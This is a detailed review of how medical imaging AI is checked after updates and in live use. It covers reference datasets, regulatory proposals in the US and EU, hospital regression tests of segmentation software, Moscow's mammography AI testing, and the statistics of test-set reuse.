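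A change control plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes. It does not, by itself, oblige anyone to notice changes in scanners or patients.

### How a reference dataset becomes the yardstick for an update

Before testing an update under a change control plan, a manufacturer needs to set the performance measures, statistical analysis and targets. A labelled reference dataset is the obvious choice for the test because the manufacturer can run the old and new versions on the same images.

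Suppose the dataset contains 200 mammograms with confirmed cancer, and the plan allows an update only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity stays above −3 percentage points. The current version flags 180 of the cancers. The new version flags 184, including 12 that the current version missed, but misses 8 that the current version caught. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 92%, and the confidence interval for the change is −2.4 to +6.4 percentage points, so the update passes.

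If the manufacturer had instead tested the versions on two different sets of 200 cancers and obtained the same totals, the interval would run from −3.6 to +7.6, and the update would fail. The result would be less certain because one set might contain cancers that are easier to detect, which can't happen when both versions are tested on the same images. The plan would also need a limit for specificity, since an update can raise sensitivity just by flagging more women.

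Repeated use weakens the test. An update whose true sensitivity is exactly 3 points lower has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries 20 such updates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Results on the same images would not be fully independent, but repeated attempts would still make a lucky pass more likely. The problem gets worse if developers can see which cases the model got wrong and adjust it to fit them. Developers therefore need to keep the test images separate from those they use to build and choose between versions.

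The old images also cannot show whether an update solves a new problem. If Kheiron had retrained Mia for version 1.8 of the Hologic software, it would have needed labelled examinations from that version to test whether the retraining worked.

### What radiologists, hospitals and researchers proposed

Of the responses to FDA's request, the Radiological Society of North America's (RSNA, 2025) gives reference datasets the largest role. The society has assembled annotated collections of chest X-rays, CT scans and other images, each split into training, validation and test sets, and it keeps the test sets from developers. RSNA proposes judging AI against labels that several experts have agreed on, supplemented by pathology and laboratory results. It also defines consistency as producing the same results from the same inputs over time, which is what a repeat test checks.

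RSNA recommends reassessing an AI tool after software upgrades, model updates, changes to scanner protocols and shifts in clinical practice. Stored images are enough to reassess it after a model update, but a new scanner protocol requires newly labelled images.

The American College of Radiology (2025) describes a review that some institutions carry out over three to six months before releasing an AI to all users. Staff first run the AI outside the clinic on a set of cases with known ground truth, then try it on a limited number of current patients. They release it only if both stages go well. Each new version needs another assessment, and staff should record the version number so they can interpret any later shift in performance.

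After that, the college relies mainly on live data. Its national registry, Assess-AI, tracks the AI's inputs and outputs, checks the outputs against radiologists' final reports and compares each hospital's results with national figures. This avoids the cost of an expert panel, but the final report is an imperfect ground truth because a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may be inclined to agree with it. Agreement would then stay high even where both are wrong. The college acknowledges that automated labelling can be flawed and wants experts to review the cases where AI and radiologist disagree, but this would not catch the errors they share.

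Comparing a hospital with others can miss a change that affects all of them. If a scanner update tripled an AI's flag rate at every hospital in a registry, each hospital would still match the national average, but a baseline from before the update would reveal the change. The registry collects technical data about the images but not the images themselves, so its data could help trace the jump to a software version, but nobody could use it to rerun the AI on the old scans.

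In its response (2025), the American Medical Informatics Association argues for continuous monitoring because static testing before approval has limits. It wants hospitals and researchers to pool their results, and it suggests a system like the one that tracks drug side effects after approval, with triggers for revalidation and correction. The response does not mention a reference dataset, although revalidation would need labelled cases.

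The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggests changing the adverse event form so that manufacturers also report on the algorithm's stability and on any shift between the training data and the device's current patients. In effect, the training data would serve as the reference dataset. This is practical because every manufacturer already has some training data, but if the training set was deliberately varied, the comparison could show a large difference on the first day, before any drift.

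### When to raise an alarm

None of these four organisations proposes a numerical alert threshold. RSNA comes closest, with rules from industrial control charts, which FDA scientists have also studied. These rules would trigger an alarm if a result lay several standard deviations from its historical average, or if several results in a row fell on the same side of that average.

RSNA also suggests recalculating the baseline after a change such as a scanner upgrade. This prevents a chart from raising the same alarm every week, but someone first has to decide whether the new level is acceptable. If the Scottish service had recalculated after the Hologic upgrade without that decision, a recall rate of about 30% would have become the new baseline. The old baseline also needs to stay on file.

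The College of Radiology recommends reassessing an AI when its results cross a threshold, when it is too slow or returns nothing, when a hospital changes its equipment or imaging protocol, and when a newly acquired clinic brings in different patients. If performance has fallen, the hospital should tell the vendor, audit a sample of cases to confirm the cause and, where patients could come to harm, return to the earlier version or switch the AI off.

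RSNA advises checking for causes outside the model first. In its experience, far more failures come from problems such as a new scanner whose unfamiliar image headers confuse the preprocessing software, or temporary staff who use the AI incorrectly. A repeat test on stored images can help staff rule out the model as the cause.

### Who should do the work and pay for it

The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, argues that vendors must be responsible for the tools they sell. Hospitals usually cannot inspect the model, so they may see that results have worsened but not know why. Many rural hospitals lack the staff to run a monitoring programme, and some have not adopted AI for that reason. The association therefore wants FDA to set standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a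 duty to keep users informed. It also suggests grants and technical help for hospitals that lack the resources for their share of the work.

More than 96% of AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The association suggests that a detailed monitoring plan could let a manufacturer get clearance for several uses with fewer applications.

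Newberger makes the legal case for manufacturers, arguing that post-market duties should apply to all types of device, including AI, even if data collection methods differ. Newberger also argues that new duties for AI alone would require Congress to change the law, and asks what authority FDA would have to add duties to devices it authorised without them. Some questions in the request seem to call for confidential information, which gives companies a reason not to answer in public.

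Manufacturers also have a practical argument on their side. The triggers that radiologists themselves list, such as new scanners, new protocols, different patients and untrained users, arise inside the hospital, often without the AI company's knowledge. A company cannot investigate an upgrade it has not heard about, and it may have no right to the images that would show the effect.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a later response on a separate docket, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful devices and discourage investment. It accepts that scrutiny should depend on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The hospitals also want monitoring to be proportionate to risk.

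The College of Radiology proposes sharing the work through registries, and asks FDA to count participation in a qualified registry, such as the college's own, towards a manufacturer's surveillance commitments. Hospitals would supply the data, which leaves open who would pay for their time. The college has an interest in FDA's decision because of its registry.

The Scottish case suggests that neither hospitals nor manufacturers can monitor drift alone, since the health service had the images and outcomes and Kheiron had the model. A workable rule would have to require hospitals to report equipment changes and manufacturers to test how those changes affect the model.

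### The duties in EU law

Since May 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required every manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. The manufacturer's surveillance plan must contain indicators and threshold values for checking whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. Imaging AI generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so manufacturers must also write safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for higher classes. The regulation lets manufacturers choose the indicators, thresholds and comparison data.

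The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Device manufacturers can build this monitoring into the surveillance system they already have.

That duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They were due to take effect on 2 August 2027, but Parliament and the Council approved a delay in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026; EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025,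 and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

Neither the manufacturers nor the bodies that certify their devices are satisfied with the extra year. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, called even August 2028 unrealistic for companies that must also follow the device rules. Team-NB, which represents the certification bodies, objects that legislators let almost two years pass without setting up procedures for its members to qualify to assess AI.

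The duty may never apply to medical devices in full. The AI Act currently lists the device rules in Section A of its first annex, which makes the high-risk requirements apply directly. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move these rules to Section B. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* adds that the high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission expressly extended them to devices. Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

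Supporters of the move say that one set of rules is enough. Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) concedes that the AI Act is more explicit about bias and the quality of training data, but argues that the device rules can address these concerns through targeted guidance. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Manufacturers would still have to monitor performance under the device rules either way, so the outcome matters less for drift than the dispute suggests.

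### Which documents call for a fixed reference dataset

None of the official documents requires a manufacturer to keep a fixed reference dataset for monitoring.

| Document | Legal force | Fixed reference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| FDA request for comment, September 2025 | None | Not required; describes static benchmarks as useful for a baseline only |
| FDA draft guidance on AI device software, January 2025 | None; still a draft in October 2026 | Suggested indirectly, since detecting shifted inputs requires something to compare them with |
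| FDA guidance on change control plans, August 2025 | Not binding, but an authorised plan is | Suggested indirectly, as a test for updates; the images need not stay the same |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding now | Silent; requires indicators and threshold values |
| EU AI Act | Binding on AI in medical devices from August 2028, unless amended | Silent on monitoring against a fixed set; requires suitable test data before release |
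| RSNA response | None | Suggested, as expert-labelled benchmarks |
| American College of Radiology response | None | Suggested, as known cases for testing before clinical use |
| American Hospital Association response | None | Silent, but proposes comparison with the training data |
| American Medical Informatics Association response | None | Silent |

When manufacturers can choose their own baseline, that choice can determine whether monitoring detects drift. Suppose an AI's flag rate starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point a month, and two manufacturers both set an alert for changes of more than two points. The first compares each month with the month before and never gets an alert, though the rate reaches 16% after a year. The second compares each month with a fixed baseline of 10% and gets an alert in the fifth month, when the rate is 12.5%.

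## Re-running the same scans after each software update

When doctors compare a patient's latest AI measurement with earlier ones, a change in the software can look like a change in the patient. Radiologists at Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, faced this problem with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. They judge its growth by comparing three MRI scans, the first typically taken about 14 months before the last. In May 2021 they began using EASE (Erasmus Automated SEgmentation), a chain of programs that outlines (segments) the tumour on each scan and calculates its volume. If an update made EASE draw slightly wider outlines, a stable tumour would seem to grow.

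### The update protocol for EASE

The hospital keeps 20 reference scans of patients who had surgery for a low-grade glioma but no other treatment. Before the release of EASE, an experienced neuroradiologist judged each outline acceptable or unacceptable and gave it a score from 1 to 5. In *EASE*, van Garderen, van der Voort and colleagues (2021) set out what happens at every update:

1. Staff process the 20 scans again with the new version.
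2. They compare the outlines with those from earlier versions. If nothing has changed, the update can go into use.
3. If any outlines have changed, an expert assesses the new results in the same way as the originals.
4. If the scores are as good as before or better, the update can go into use.
5. If the volume of any accepted outline has changed by more than 25%, the hospital treats the new version as incompatible with the old one. Later reports carry a warning, and radiologists must reprocess a patient's earlier scans before they compare volumes.

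A new version can draw better outlines than the old one and still make the old measurements useless for comparison with new ones. The last step deals with this problem, which an accuracy test would miss.

The 25% limit is stricter than the clinical definition of growth. Under the usual guideline, a tumour has grown if the product of its two diameters has risen by 25%, which corresponds to a rise of about 40% in volume (1.25^1.5 ≈ 1.40). But an update that enlarged every outline by 20% would stay within the limit. A tumour that had really grown from 10 ml to 11.7 ml would then measure 14 ml, which meets the 40% threshold. The rule flags only large changes in individual scans, so it can miss a moderate change across all of them. Checking the average change as well would catch such a shift.

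The neuroradiologist rejected 7 of the 20 outlines at the first release, so the volume rule covers only 13 scans. Rejections were also common in clinical use, where radiologists rejected 38 of 162 outlines in the first three months.

### A radiotherapy upgrade at MD Anderson

Radiotherapy planners outline healthy organs on a CT scan to limit the radiation each organ receives. RayStation, a planning program made by RaySearch Laboratories, includes AI models that draw these outlines. In 2022, physicists at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston commissioned the models in version 11B, which means they tested the models before anyone used them on patients. When the hospital upgraded to version 2024A in June 2025, the physicists repeated the tests on the same scans. Software engineers call this a regression test, a check for whether an update has made something worse.

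Barati, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, report results for 95 patients and 45 organs. Seventy-five of the patients came from the earlier tests: 18 each for the head and neck, the chest and the male pelvis, and 21 for the breast. The other 20 had abdominal scans, which the hospital was testing for the first time. The physicists compared the AI's outlines with those that doctors had approved for treatment, using three measures:

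- The Dice score is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). If each outline encloses 100 ml and they share 90 ml, the score is 180/200, or 0.9.
- The mean surface distance is the average gap between the two surfaces.
- The 95% Hausdorff distance is the gap that 95% of the surface stays within, so it reflects the worst parts of an outline but ignores the most extreme.

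Dice scores are hard to compare between organs of different sizes. If the AI draws a sphere with a radius 1 mm too large, the score is 0.93 when the true radius is 20 mm, but only 0.59 when it is 3 mm. This helps explain why the brainstem scored 0.89 in the new version and the right cochlea, a tiny organ in the inner ear, only 0.71.

Results for most organs changed little. The score for the mandible (the lower jaw) rose from 0.87 to 0.89, and its 95% Hausdorff distance fell from 11.1 to 9.4 mm. On the chest scans, results improved slightly for the oesophagus and one lung, and worsened slightly for the other lung. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Comparing 16 head and neck organs on three measures took 48 statistical tests. Seven gave p-values below 0.05, and about two or three would be expected to do so even if the update had no average effect.

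Barati and colleagues report that the vendor updated the models for eight existing organs and added three new ones. Their list of updated models does not include the mandible, lungs or cochleae, although the paper describes the improvements as consistent with the vendor's release notes. An unchanged model should draw the same outline on the same scan, so either the list is incomplete or something else in the comparison changed. A hospital that retested only the listed organs would have missed the differences in the unlisted ones.

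The test had no fixed pass marks. Barati and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on thresholds for individual organs, and they warn against reading their results as a universal pass-or-fail rule. The physicists judged the head and neck, chest and pelvis models consistent enough to keep, and accepted the abdominal models, which scored 0.95 on average. They rejected the breast models, which scored 0.66, and had also rejected them in the previous version.

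The most serious failures barely affect the averages. In one patient, the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall, and in another it outlined a shoulder as the right breast. Barati and colleagues therefore recommend reporting such cases separately and sending them to the vendor.

They also advise hospitals to keep their own benchmark datasets, and their results show why. The hospital's doctors use the label "spinal cord" for the spinal canal around it, so comparing the AI's outline of the cord with that label made the new version look worse than it was. The low breast scores probably also reflect a difference between the hospital's outlining conventions and those in the training data. Another hospital's dataset would have followed other conventions.

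### Comparing the two versions with each other

Barati and colleagues compared each version with the doctors' outlines. This can hide a change, because two quite different outlines can be equally far from the correct one. Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, first compared the versions with each other, as the Rotterdam protocol does. They then checked only the organs whose outlines had changed noticeably against the doctors' versions. They tested three versions of Siemens' AI-Rad Companion Organs RT on 109 patients and 28 organs at a hospital in Tokyo.

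The results for the rectum show the advantage of this order. The outlines from before and after the first update had an average Dice score of only 0.87 against each other, but both sets averaged 0.85 against the doctors' outlines, so that score alone would not have revealed the change. The new outline was too short in 9 of 25 patients, and in one patient the software also drew stray patches well away from the rectum. The largest gap between the AI's surface and the doctors' rose from an average of 0.76 cm to 1.13 cm. The vendor's documentation did not mention the change.

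Direct comparison also saves work, since it left doctors with 9 organs to examine instead of 28. But it cannot show whether a change is good or bad. For example, the second update also changed the bladder outlines, and most of them improved.

### Why medical physicists test against a stable standard

Radiotherapy departments were testing equipment against a fixed baseline long before they had AI. A linear accelerator, the machine that produces the treatment beam, can slowly go out of adjustment, and the error can't be seen by looking at the patient. Physicists therefore measure the beam when a new machine is commissioned and repeat the measurements later. *Electron beam energy QA* describes the American scheme as daily, monthly and annual tests for deviations from the values recorded at commissioning. In *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b*, written for the American Association of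 Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), Krauss, Balik and colleagues (2023) add tests after maintenance and upgrades. They want each clinic to choose its tests according to the risks in its own treatments.

The nearest precedent for AI is the testing of software that calculates radiation doses. Geurts, Jacqmin and colleagues (2022), in *AAPM MEDICAL PHYSICS PRACTICE GUIDELINE 5.b*, tell physicists to choose a set of reference treatment plans at commissioning and recalculate them every year or after an upgrade. The new doses should agree with the originals to within 1% or 1 mm. The test checks only the calculation, so physicists don't have to measure a beam.

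Geurts and colleagues also recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the file changes, its checksum almost certainly changes too. A hospital with access to an AI's model files could use checksums to detect an unannounced update within seconds, then run the reference scans to find out whether the update matters.

Re-running the same scans suits a locked model, which should give the same output for the same input. Such a model does not wear out like a machine, so the timing of runs should depend less on the calendar than on events such as a software update or a new computer. Khanmohammadi, Ghassemi and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology*, recommend extra runs of the reference dataset after downtime or hardware changes. They are writing about language models, but the same reasoning applies to imaging. Periodic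 runs are still a worthwhile precaution against unannounced changes.

An AAPM subcommittee noted in *Quality assurance and training procedures for computer-aided detection and diagnosis systems* (2013) that software for detecting disease on images still had no quality assurance requirements in clinical use. Mahmood and colleagues propose as a model the US law on mammography quality, which requires acceptance tests, continuing quality control and a yearly comparison of mammogram findings with biopsy results. The yearly comparison goes beyond re-running the same scans because it needs results from recent patients.

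### How many scans the reference set needs

If an update introduces a fault that affects 5% of patients, each randomly chosen reference scan has a 95% chance of being unaffected. A set of 20 scans, the size of Rotterdam's, would therefore have a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of missing the fault. To have at least a 95% chance of including an affected scan, a hospital needs 59 scans, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05.

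| Share of patients affected | Chance that 20 scans include none | Scans needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2.2% | 64% | 135 |
| 1.2% | 79% | 249 |
| 0.4% | 92% | 748 |

The last three rows use real failure rates. *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* (Temple and Rowbottom, 2024) examined AI outlines of four organs in 500 head and neck patients at a British cancer centre. Gross failures occurred in 1.2% of outlines overall, ranging from 0.4% for the brainstem to 2.2% for the mandible. These failures all occurred within one software version and were not caused by an update, but they show how rare a serious fault can be.

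The volume rule for EASE is weaker than it appears in the table. With only 13 accepted scans, there is a 51% chance that none shows a fault that affects 5% of scans. The Tokyo hospital found stray rectum patches in its set of 25 patients, but if the true rate was 4%, a set of that size had a 36% chance of containing none.

Re-running the scans reveals a fault only if the reference dataset includes a scan that the fault affects and the fault changes that scan's result by more than the tolerance. One scan is enough to reveal a fault that affects every scan, such as a wrong image scale.

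### Which cases to include

The calculation assumes random selection, but a hospital can do better by choosing some cases deliberately. Suppose a fault affects 5% of patients, exactly those with metal dental fillings. One scan from this group is then enough to catch it, compared with 59 chosen at random. If the fault affects only half of these patients, scans from five of them give a 97% chance of catching it.

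Past failures can help in choosing hard cases. Of the 24 gross failures that Temple and Rowbottom found, 15 involved unusual anatomy (often after surgery), 4 involved dental artefacts and 3 involved an unusual position on the scanner. In one patient, the AI included a surgical metal plate in the outline of the jaw. Some prostate patients in the Houston and Tokyo studies had a gel spacer between the prostate and the rectum, and Barati and colleagues found that the spacer made the outlines less accurate. Mahmood and colleagues also recommend including infrequent cases and images with known artefacts.

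The set needs typical cases as well as difficult ones, with results reported separately, because difficult cases alone would give a misleading picture of everyday performance. It also needs a few scans from each scanner and protocol, because a fault in file conversion may affect only one manufacturer's images. Covering every combination soon requires a lot of expert labeling. A hospital with four scanners that wanted 59 random scans from each would need experts to label 236 scans.

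A hospital can compare two software versions without ground-truth labels. It could run several hundred unlabelled scans through both, then ask experts to examine only those on which the versions disagree. That would make even the larger numbers in the table feasible.

### How to choose a tolerance

If nobody has intended to change the software, the tolerance for differences between runs can be just large enough to allow for rounding. After an intended update, differences are expected, and the hospital has to decide which matter.

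Tomita and colleagues tried two sets of limits for comparing versions. The looser set (a Dice score of 0.9, an average gap of 0.2 cm and a largest gap of 1 cm) flagged only the brain and the rectum. The stricter set (0.99, 0.05 cm and 0.2 cm) also flagged the bladder, where the model had really changed, and the lenses of the eyes, where the outline had grown by only a single 2 mm slice. Tomita and colleagues prefer the stricter limits, which seems right for a first step, since a flag only leads someone to look at the images.

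Temple and Rowbottom instead derived their limits from normal variation. They measured Dice scores in 50 patients and set each organ's failure limit three standard deviations below its average. The mandible averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its limit is 0.85. The limit for the right parotid, a salivary gland, is only 0.51 (the published average and standard deviation are rounded). This rule allows larger drops in score for organs on which the AI is less consistent.

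A third approach sets limits according to the effect on treatment. Barati and colleagues calculated the dose to each organ with the AI's outline and with the doctors'. The oesophagus had a respectable average Dice score of 0.79 on chest scans, but the AI's outline often stopped short, and the average dose was wrong by as much as 46% of the prescribed dose. Small errors in the liver and kidney outlines affected the dose much less. Limits based on dose take more work to set, but they reflect what happens to the patient.

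The baseline has to stay fixed whatever the tolerance, as it does for slow drift in live data. Three updates that each enlarge a tumour outline by 10% enlarge it by 33% in total, but each stays within a 25% limit if it is compared only with the previous version.

### What these protocols leave undetected

Because the stored scans never change, neither protocol can detect a change in the live images. Within weeks of its release, for example, EASE measured a volume increase of more than 40% in four patients whose tumours the radiologists judged to be stable. The cause was inconsistent outlining, possibly because image brightness differed slightly between scans. The software was working exactly as it had on the reference set. Van Garderen and colleagues note that measuring this kind of inconsistency would require scanning patients twice within a short time, which would burden the patients.

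A repeat test can also pass software that is consistently wrong. Under the Rotterdam protocol, an update can go into use if it leaves all 20 outlines unchanged, even though the neuroradiologist rejected 7 of them. The doctors' outlines are not always right either. In the British study, 20 of 44 apparent failures turned out to be poor manual outlines. Reusing the same 20 scans also makes it easier for developers to tune their updates to them.

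The remaining safeguard against rare faults is a person who checks each new outline. Erasmus MC requires this, and Barati and colleagues insist on it. Temple and Rowbottom are less sure, because people who almost never see an error may overlook one, and they suggest concentrating on the riskier cases. Their concern is reasonable, but a hospital could not safely drop individual checks based on 20 reference scans. A failure that affects 1.2% of scans would be absent from a set that small about four times out of five.

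## Moscow's repeated testing of a mammography AI

Moscow's health department uses stored scans as an admission test for commercial imaging AI, and a developer can retake the test with an improved version. Erasmus MC and MD Anderson, by contrast, re-ran stored scans to check whether a new version of their software still worked like the old one. The department's Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine has run the tests since 2020, and products that pass can process examinations from the city's hospitals and clinics. By early 2025, 52 AI models had processed almost 14 million examinations. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows one of them, Celsus Mammography, from its first test until the city's compulsory health insurance system began paying for its use in January 2023.

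The centre runs the programme, assembled the test images, set the pass marks and carried out the tests. Its staff also devised the method. *Methodology for testing and monitoring artificial intelligence-based software for medical diagnostics* (Vasiliev and Vlazimirsky, 2023) describes it. The Celsus study has nine authors, seven from the centre and two from the developer, so nobody independent of those two organisations evaluated the results.

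### Tests on 4 and 100 stored examinations

In functional testing, a radiologist checks whether the AI's output is complete and readable. The test used four examinations, from women aged 56 to 68, half of them with signs of disease. Version 0.14.0 of Celsus failed because its output lacked the label "For research purposes only" and marked findings in colour, which is hard to make out on the monochrome monitors used for mammography. The developer corrected both faults, and the software passed the retest. Four examinations are enough to find faults like these because they appear on every image.

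The next stage, which the programme calls calibration testing, measures diagnostic accuracy. The reference dataset held examinations of 100 women aged 48 to 71, half "with pathology" and half without. Eight Moscow facilities had taken the examinations between March 2018 and February 2020 on machines from three manufacturers.

Two radiologists, each with more than five years' experience in mammography, labelled the images. They could consult the women's medical records, earlier mammograms and any biopsies from the following 12 months. "With pathology" meant category 3, 4 or 5 on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale, on which 1 means nothing is wrong and 5 means cancer is very likely. Biopsies confirmed the malignant cases, but only the radiologists' agreement supported the benign labels. The set included only examinations on which both radiologists agreed, which probably made it easier than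 everyday work.

To pass, the AI needed an AUC of at least 0.81, the lower end of the confidence interval that the centre had found for radiologists, and no accuracy measure could fall more than 10% below the developer's claim. The second requirement is easier to meet if the developer claims lower accuracy. Celsus, for example, at first claimed a specificity of only 0.68 and achieved 0.84.

| Version | When tested | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
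|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | Before live use | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0.15.0 | Before live use | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.16.0 | Around month 9 of live use | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.17.0 | Around month 15 of live use | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.18.0 | Before insurance adoption | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Version 0.14.0 failed on both counts, because its AUC was too low and its sensitivity was 14% below the claimed 0.72. Over the next month, the developer added training data, changed the image preprocessing and replaced the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Version 0.15.0 then scored exactly 0.81 and went into live use. (The study's abstract gives the starting accuracy as 0.77, but a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.84 in two equal groups make 0.73.)

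### Monitoring in live use

From March 2021 to December 2022, 112 facilities using machines from ten manufacturers sent the AI 601,609 examinations, and it processed all but 8,348. Each month, the centre counted two kinds of technical defect: examinations for which the AI returned nothing, and those for which it analysed fewer than the four standard images. The limit for each was 10% of the month's examinations. Defects exceeded this limit several times, peaking in the first five months and again in months 12 and 19, but their average rate fell from 9.0% to 1.0%.

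Most of the defects were incomplete analyses. The causes included badly configured mammography machines, wrong settings entered by technicians, faults in the city's image archive and errors by the developer. Re-running the 100 stored examinations would not have revealed the machine and technician errors.

For clinical monitoring, one expert radiologist reviewed a random sample of 20 examinations a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022, 1,160 in all. From 2022, the expert scored how well the AI had located and interpreted the findings. Full agreement earned 1 point, an incomplete answer 0.5, a false alarm 0.25 and a miss 0. The average score rose from 63.4% to 72.0% of the maximum.

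The score dipped in months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to a change of expert in month 15. But version 0.17.0 was installed in the same month, so it could also have caused the dip. The centre could have distinguished between the two explanations by asking both experts to score the same stored outputs.

Radiologists who used the AI could also click to record whether they agreed with it. Thirty-three of them gave 8,406 responses and agreed in 6,661 (79.2%). This agreement rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Responding was voluntary, the responses amount to about 1.4% of the live examinations, and the radiologists read each examination after the AI, so its answer may have influenced theirs. Also, about 90% of the live examinations with a recorded BI-RADS category were in category 1 or 2. An AI that never flagged anything would have matched the radiologists on that 90%, which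 is higher than the 79.2% agreement rate.

The study did not record recall rates, cancer detection rates or interval cancers. Its figures for sensitivity, specificity and AUC therefore depend entirely on the reference dataset of 100.

### Whether the images stayed fixed and hidden

Vasilev and colleagues call the test sets "static" and describe only one set of 100, which implies that they reused the same images in all five calibration tests. The published results cast some doubt on this. With 50 women with pathology and 50 without, sensitivity and specificity must be multiples of 0.02. They are in the first four tests, but the fifth gave a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.93. A set with 46 women with pathology and 54 without would fit all the accuracy figures for that test. The centre may have replaced some images, revised some labels or left out some examinations, but Vasilev and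 colleagues report no such change.

The same puzzle appears with a second product, Third Opinion Mammograms. In August 2026, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues reported seven calibration tests of it in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*. The reference dataset was probably the same one, since it again included 100 women aged 48 to 71 in two equal groups. Sensitivity and specificity in the sixth test were both 0.81, which is again impossible with two groups of 50.

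Neither study makes clear whether the developer could see the images or their labels. The programme's chest X-ray tests were stricter. Ibragimov, Arzamasov and colleagues (2023), in *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis*, report that developers received 100 X-rays without the diagnoses, and a team that failed the first test took the second on 100 new X-rays.

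*Approach to a preparation of dataset combining digital mammographic images* (Kazarinova, Vasilev and colleagues, March 2025) describes two of the programme's sets of 100 examinations. The programme had used them to check developers' accuracy claims and to fine-tune AI products, and has since published them. The Celsus study cites this paper as the source of its calibration set, but the details do not quite match, because the published examinations come from women aged 40 to 70 and from one manufacturer's machines. If a developer had tuned a model on the images used to test it, a high score would mean little. There is no evidence that Celsus did so, but the published images can no longer serve as a secret test.

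Withholding the labels does not fully protect a test set. In the chest X-ray tests, the programme sent the images to the developers' servers. A developer who kept the images could have hired radiologists to label them.

### What the rising scores show

Each calibration test examined a new version of Celsus on old images, so the rising scores are evidence about the software, not about drift. The scores do not show which changes helped, because the developer made several at once. Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge in the second study that their design cannot isolate the effect of a particular update.

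Chance accounts for some of the differences. With 50 women in each group, an AUC of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.90, so version 0.15.0 could have been well below the pass mark. The last three versions, at 0.91, 0.94 and 0.91, are indistinguishable. But the rise from 0.73 to 0.91 between the first and third tests is about three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Third Opinion's AUC rose less steadily: 0.83, 0.78, 0.84, 0.89, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.92. The programme passed it at the third test even though its specificity was 11% below the developer's claim.

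For each version, the centre also chose the decision threshold that gave the highest Youden's index on the test images, which overstates sensitivity and specificity. This kind of test would miss a badly set threshold, such as Mia's in Scotland.

Results on stored images may also be poor predictors of live performance. In the chest X-ray experiment, the average AUC across developers was 0.88 in the tests before admission and 0.75 at the end of a month of live use. Overfitting probably doesn't explain all of this gap. In live use, a language program extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, which are less reliable than expert labels, and nobody had removed the difficult images.

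### How a score can rise without a better AI

Good medical test images are hard to obtain, so developers are tempted to reuse them. Using simulations, Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk at the FDA found in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can overfit to a test set, matching the peculiarities of its cases, even if the developer sees only the algorithm's overall score.

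An extreme example shows how this is possible. Suppose a developer submits 101 programs to a test on 100 mammograms and learns only the accuracy of each. The programs are worthless because they label each image "cancer" or "no cancer" at random. By luck, about half of them score above 50% and most of the others score below. The developer reverses all the answers of the programs that scored below 50%, which raises their scores above 50%, and then has all 101 programs vote on each image.

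After the reversals, the programs are right on about 54 of the 100 test images on average, and their majority vote is right on about 79. On new patients, the vote is still right only half the time. The developer never saw a label, but each score gave a little information about the labels, and the vote combined the information from all 101 scores.

The effect shrinks with fewer tests or a larger set. With 5 programs instead of 101, the vote would be right on only about 57 of the 100 images. With 101 programs and 10,000 images, it would be right on about 53%. An honest developer who learned only five overall scores would therefore probably gain little from them, and reuse alone poorly explains the rise in Celsus's results. Access to the labels would matter far more, since a program that had stored all 100 answers would score 100% on the first attempt.

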